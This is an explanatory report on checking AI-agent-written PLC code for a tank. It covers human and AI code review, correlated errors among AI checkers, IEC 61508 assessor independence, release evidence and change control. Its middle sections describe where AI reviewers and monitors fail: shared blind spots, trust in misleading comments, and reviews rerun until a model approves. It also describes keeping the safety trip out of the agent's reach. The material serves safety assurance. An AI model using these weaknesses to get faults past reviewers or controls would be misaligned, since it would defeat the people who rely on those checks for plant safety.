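There are few figures on how many defects people find when they review PLC code. For software in general, IfSQ's *Code Inspection Powers Up Testing Strategies*, a digest of older research, reports that design and code inspections together usually remove at least 70 percent of a product's defects. At a NASA laboratory, code inspection found 20 to 60 percent more errors than testing. In a formal inspection, several people go slowly through the code line by line, so an engineer who skims the tank program between two other jobs will probably find fewer defects.

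Faults also get past compulsory review. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) identified 516 reviews that had caught a security defect in Google's Chromium OS and 239 defects that had escaped review. The researchers collected the two groups separately, so the numbers don't give a detection rate. Pakonen reports in *Model-Checking I&C Logics* that model checking exposed 66 confirmed design issues in control logic for Finnish nuclear plants between 2008 and 2020, some of which led to design changes. *Oops! Examples of I&C design issues detected with model checking*, also by Pakonen, presents seven of them and discusses why only formal verification had revealed them.

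AI reviewers now find many of the bugs that people miss. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 1,000 past changes to public software projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, got five comments per change. It named the bug in 79.6 percent of cases where human reviewers had caught it before the change went in, and in 64.2 percent of cases where people noticed it only afterwards. The lower rate suggests that AI has trouble with the same bugs as people, though the two groups of bugs may differ in other ways.

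None of this was PLC code. On one large company's private code, scores were up to 25.5 percent lower, partly because more of the bugs depended on facts about the project that weren't in the changed lines. Agents also sometimes trusted misleading comments. The tank program is private too, and a comment giving LT1's range as 0 to 4 metres would look authoritative to any reader.

Combining automatic checks with an AI reviewer can catch more defects than automatic checks alone. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes an AI system whose developers planted 65 defects in its analysis code. Automatic checks and an AI reviewer together stopped 64 of them. The automatic checks missed 47, and the models tried as reviewers caught between 31 and 46 of those. The best-scoring model also rejected 40 of 69 harmless changes. An unattended process can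 tolerate this because a false rejection only leads to another attempt, but an engineer who had to investigate each rejection would soon stop taking them seriously.

### When a person relies on the machine's review

An owner might keep an engineer in the process and have them work from an AI-written review. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who worked this way found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and saved no time. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), one developer feared that colleagues would assume the review bot had already reported everything worth reporting. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly warns that when agents write the description of a developer's change, the developer may accept the authoritative-looking text without checking it, and an error in it then distorts the later steps of the review.

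The problem may grow with time. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) report that the volume of AI-written code makes reviews shallower, which leaves reviewers less skilled. Most of this evidence is opinion, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of fatigue and misplaced trust among people who review AI-written code.

An owner can test a reviewer without waiting for those studies by having someone plant known dangerous faults in copies of the tank program and counting how many the reviewer finds. A reviewer who misses 10 percent of such faults has less than a 5 percent chance of catching 29 in a row. The test works for an engineer, an AI model or the two together, as long as the planted faults resemble the ones agents make.

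### Should an engineer still validate the result?

System integrators and security agencies think people should stay involved. *Using AI In Large-Scale Control System Migrations* (2026), a Control System Integrators Association article in Automation World, assigns repetitive work to AI and leaves engineers responsible for validation and technical decisions. *The Control Engineering Skills That Matter More as AI Capabilities Expand* (Brooks-Zak, 2026) argues that process knowledge and judgment become more important as AI takes over programming. CISA and its partners add that people who stay involved keep the skills they need in an emergency.

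However, many of the practitioners in *3100 Opinions* say that automated review catches real defects and works best where people struggle, such as in following data from one file to another. Unlike a hurried human reviewer, machine checks also leave a record and can run again after every edit.

For finding faults, the answer depends on the kind of fault:

| Fault | Case | Check that finds it | Could a person find it by reading the code? |
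|---|---|---|---|
| Output set in two places | Maintenance line that starts P1 | Static analysis, model checking | Yes |
| Wrong priority when two conditions coincide | Setpoint in the coking refinery | Forced inputs in combination | Yes |
| Rare sequence of events | Reset button held down after a trip | Model checking | Yes, with patience |
| Arithmetic overflow | Level that drops to −399 centimetres | Test on the real controller | Yes, if they know its integer size |
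| Hidden trigger | Logic bomb in a library block | Model checking that includes the block | Yes, if they open the block |
| Wrong number in a list | Range of LT1 | Property from the data sheet, loop check | Only with the data sheet |
| Misread signal | Gripper that never opened | Plant model from another source | Only with the signal description |
| Slow device | V1 on a cold morning | Timing the installed valve | No |
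| Wiring or mounting error | Swapped switch wires, float at the wrong height | Loop check, water trial | No |
| Requirement that nobody wrote down | Monthly cleaning | Hazard study with operators | Only if they know the plant |

A person who has only the code might find the top five, and tools can search for them more thoroughly if somebody has stated the right property or expected result. Finding any of the other five requires a fact from outside the program.

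People can supply many of those facts, but code review is a late and awkward place to do it. The operator who knows about the monthly cleaning probably doesn't read Structured Text. She can contribute in the hazard study and by watching simulated fills on the operator display and pointing out what looks odd. The simulation helps because people don't remember everything they know when asked in a meeting. Plant knowledge is therefore a good reason to keep operators and process engineers in the project, but a weaker reason to keep them reading code.

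Signing off a check makes someone responsible for it but doesn't find faults. The supervisor at Texas City who initialled the alarm checks, for example, was responsible for them. A responsible person helps only if they have time to look at the evidence, enough knowledge to understand it and the authority to say no. They can then refuse to release the tank because the dipstick reading is missing, even if they haven't read any of the program.

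### How much a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 10 percent of the dangerous faults in a program. If their misses are independent, both miss the same 1 percent of the faults (10 percent of 10 percent). Now suppose that 30 percent of each checker's misses come from a cause they share, such as the same faulty signal list. Then 3 percent of the faults get past both for that reason, and about another 0.5 percent (7 percent of 7 percent) get past both by coincidence. Out of 1,000 dangerous faults, about 35 get through instead of 10.

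A third checker with the same weakness barely helps, because it also misses the 3 percent of faults that the first two share. A worse checker that uses a different source of information helps more. If the second checker misses 20 percent of the faults, but for reasons unrelated to the first checker's misses, only 2 percent get past both. The dipstick in the water trial is this kind of checker, since it reveals few kinds of fault but a mistake in the signal list can't affect its reading.

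Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, describe the overlap with a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors. If the checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the faults, then:

missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checks each miss 10 percent of errors and the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.3, both miss the same error 3.7 percent of the time. Gorbett and colleagues measured ρ for 15 openly available models that judged whether simple claims were true, reading the judgments from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. With 10 percent misses, that would reduce joint misses from 4.2 to 3.3 percent. But if the model from the other family missed 14 percent, joint misses would rise back to 4.1 percent. In the experiment, pairing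 across families lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one method of reading the models, but raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another.

Larger panels have the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another. Their combined votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators in 90.9 percent of cases. Some of the remaining cases may be fair disagreement about language, but mathematics leaves less room for that. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on 17 of them (5.2 percent), more than twice the share predicted by the correlations between pairs of models. More accurate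 models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that their errors are more alike.

Code shows the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write a program from a missile-defence specification that researchers had used in a similar experiment in 1986. They ran the 48 versions that passed an acceptance test on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with an expected 115 if the failures had been independent. Many versions, written in different languages by agents from different vendors, computed the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

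A majority vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. But the vote couldn't remove a mistake that most of the group shared, and the worst groups failed 419 times. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, votes among three or five programs brought only 43 or 44 percent of the improvement they would have brought if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30 percent when a single model had written them all.

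The 27 programmers in the 1986 experiment were human, and their failures overlapped too, so a second reader isn't independent just because they are human. An engineer who checks LT1's range against the faulty signal list will approve it, just as an agent would.

Some of an AI reviewer's errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues give a model a claim and its opposite. For the tank, these could be "XV1 closes when its input turns false" and "XV1 stays open when its input turns false". A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them. The method can't detect the error if the model consistently interprets the signal backwards, because the model then accepts only the false claim.

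### Independence in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 defines independence in terms of people and their employers. Its scale applies to the assessor, who judges whether a safety system achieves the safety it should. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the standard's table, which amounts to this:

| SIL | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person who didn't work on the system |
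| 2 | An independent person, or an independent department if the design is new or complex |
| 3 | An independent department, or an independent organisation if the design is new or complex |
| 4 | An independent organisation |

The tank's trip needs SIL 2. An experienced colleague from outside the project could assess a hard-wired trip, but if an agent has written the trip logic for a safety PLC, the method is new enough that the assessor should come from another department.

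A small company may have no such department and have to hire an assessor, as Omron points out. A large company's own safety group can count as an independent organisation if its management and resources are separate. Testing companies such as Intertek (2026) sell independent assessments for SIL 3 and above. According to ABB, the process industry standard, IEC 61511, has looser independence requirements, so the owner should decide early which of the two standards the assessment will follow.

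A second AI model can't be the assessor because it is not a person, department or organisation. The stronger objection is practical. Independence protects the assessment from pressure by a project manager who is behind schedule. A model has no career to protect, but if the project team controls its instructions, version and number of runs, the team can repeat the review until the model approves. A second model can still be useful as the assessor's tool if people outside the project run it and keep every result, including the rejections.

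### What to require before release

The evidence should match the worst harm that could follow if the agent's program misbehaved and the separate protection failed as well.

| Worst harm | Example | Evidence before release | Release without code review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | A tank of rinse water stops filling at 3 metres | Every automatic check passed on the delivered file, site tests, a rehearsed rollback | Defensible |
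| Equipment damage | P1 overheats | The same, plus proved interlocks, simulated device faults and a protective device outside the program | Defensible if the owner can bear the loss |
| Injury | Flammable liquid overflows | The same, plus a trip that the agent can't change and that independent people have assessed | Defensible for the filling program, but not for the trip |
| Mass harm | A toxic cloud reaches a town | The same, plus assessment by an independent organisation and engineers who read the control logic | Not defensible at present |

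The last row is stricter because the protection must almost never fail. If society will tolerate the toxic release once in a million years, and the control program causes 0.0876 demands a year, the protection may fail only about once in 88,000 demands. A single mistake in a shared drawing could account for all the failures this limit allows, and no test could show that such mistakes are rare enough. Engineers who read the logic can't show it either, but they provide another chance to notice the mistake, at a cost that is small compared with the harm.

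### An assurance case for the tank

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a safety claim to the evidence for it. The author breaks the main claim into smaller ones until test results, proofs or measurements can support each of them directly. For the tank, the main claim is that it overflows at most once in 2,000 years:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would make it false |
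|---|---|---|
| The filling system needs the trip at most 0.0876 times a year | Proofs of the six properties, simulated fills, water trial, later a count of trips | The program and the plant model contain the same error |
| The trip fails at most once in 175 demands | Failure data for the switch and XV1, yearly tests of the whole trip | The switch sticks more often in this liquid than the data suggest |
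| No single error defeats both | Hard-wired trip with its own sensor, no access for the agent | The agent drew the trip's wiring diagram |
| The controller runs the program that passed | Hashes, signature, comparison with the signed file | A technician changed the program during a night repair |

The first two claims give the target of 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year (0.0876 ÷ 175), but only if the third claim justifies multiplying them. The fourth connects all the software evidence to the real tank. Each piece of evidence may itself need support. A proof, for example, is only as reliable as the checker that produced it, and Dantas and colleagues list compliance with safety standards among the open problems for the checker ESBMC.

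An agent could write the first two columns in minutes, and they would read well, but a persuasive document can create false confidence. A British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that its safety case had missed the danger and that the people involved had already assumed the aircraft was safe. The person who decides on release should therefore spend most of the available time on the last column. For the third claim, that means finding out who drew the wiring diagram and from which documents.

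### What to repeat after a change

The US federal process safety rule requires written procedures for managing changes to the plants it covers. CISA and its partners advise putting an AI system's recommendations through a plant's existing change procedure. When an agent makes the changes, the hard part is deciding how much of the evidence each change affects.

If the agent raises V1's alarm delay from 10 seconds to 15, all the automatic checks run again, because every edit cancels the earlier verdicts. On site, a technician needs to repeat only the alarm test. But the size of an edit doesn't determine how much checking it needs. Raising the stop level from 4 metres to 4.4 also changes just one number, but it cuts the time between a missed stop and the trip from 5 minutes to 100 seconds, so the hazard study should cover it. The owner can keep a list of settings that affect the hazard study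 and let the agent propose new values for them but not adopt them.

Replacing a device can require changes to the program and new tests. If maintenance staff replace LT1 with a transmitter that measures from 0 to 6 metres, the old program still stops filling at 16.8 milliamps, but that signal now means 4.8 metres, so the trip has to end every fill. The owner has to correct the signal list, the program, the stop-level property (now 14.7 milliamps) and the plant model, then repeat the loop check and the water trial. Even an identical replacement for V1 needs a new timing test, because the earlier measurement was made on the old valve.

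When the vendor updates the model behind the agent, the program in the controller and the evidence for it stay the same, but the evidence about the agent no longer applies, including its validation as a tool and any score it achieved on planted faults. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the share of bugs that the leading reviewer found rose from 47.7 to 71.9 percent between February and July 2026. An update can also make a model worse at finding one kind of fault even if its average score improves, so the owner should repeat the planted-fault test after each update. If the model also chooses setpoints in the running plant, the update changes the plant's behaviour and needs the same treatment as a new device.

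Frequent small changes keep any version of the program from building up an operating record. The tank fills once a week, so an agent that improves the program every week replaces each version after a single fill. The owner could limit releases to a few a year, apart from urgent repairs, and have people review the hazard study at fixed intervals. Someone has to be responsible for this work after the project team leaves. Automation World's *Beyond Commissioning* (2026) argues that manufacturers need clearer ownership of their industrial software and support plans that last beyond the start-up.

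### Who answers for an accident

If the tank overflows and injures someone, the agent can't be held responsible. The owner, who runs the plant, has duties to the people who work there. If the tank came as a packaged machine, its manufacturer signed a declaration of conformity. In the European Union, a new product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective machine without proving negligence, and the manufacturer can't avoid liability by arguing that an agent wrote the code.

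The manufacturer or owner could then try to recover the money from the agent's vendor, but the claim would depend on the contract and on how the vendor told customers to use the product. An owner who had skipped the engineers' review that Siemens describes, for example, would probably have a weak case.

CISA and its partners advise owners to define the roles of everyone who develops, deploys and operates an AI system, so that nobody disputes them after an accident. For the tank, the record could list the process engineer who set the trip at 4.6 metres, the person who approved the six properties, the assessor of the trip and the manager who released the plant. Each of them should have had enough information and time to decide well. An engineer who signs for several hundred pages of code after one afternoon has had neither, so the signature mainly serves to assign blame.
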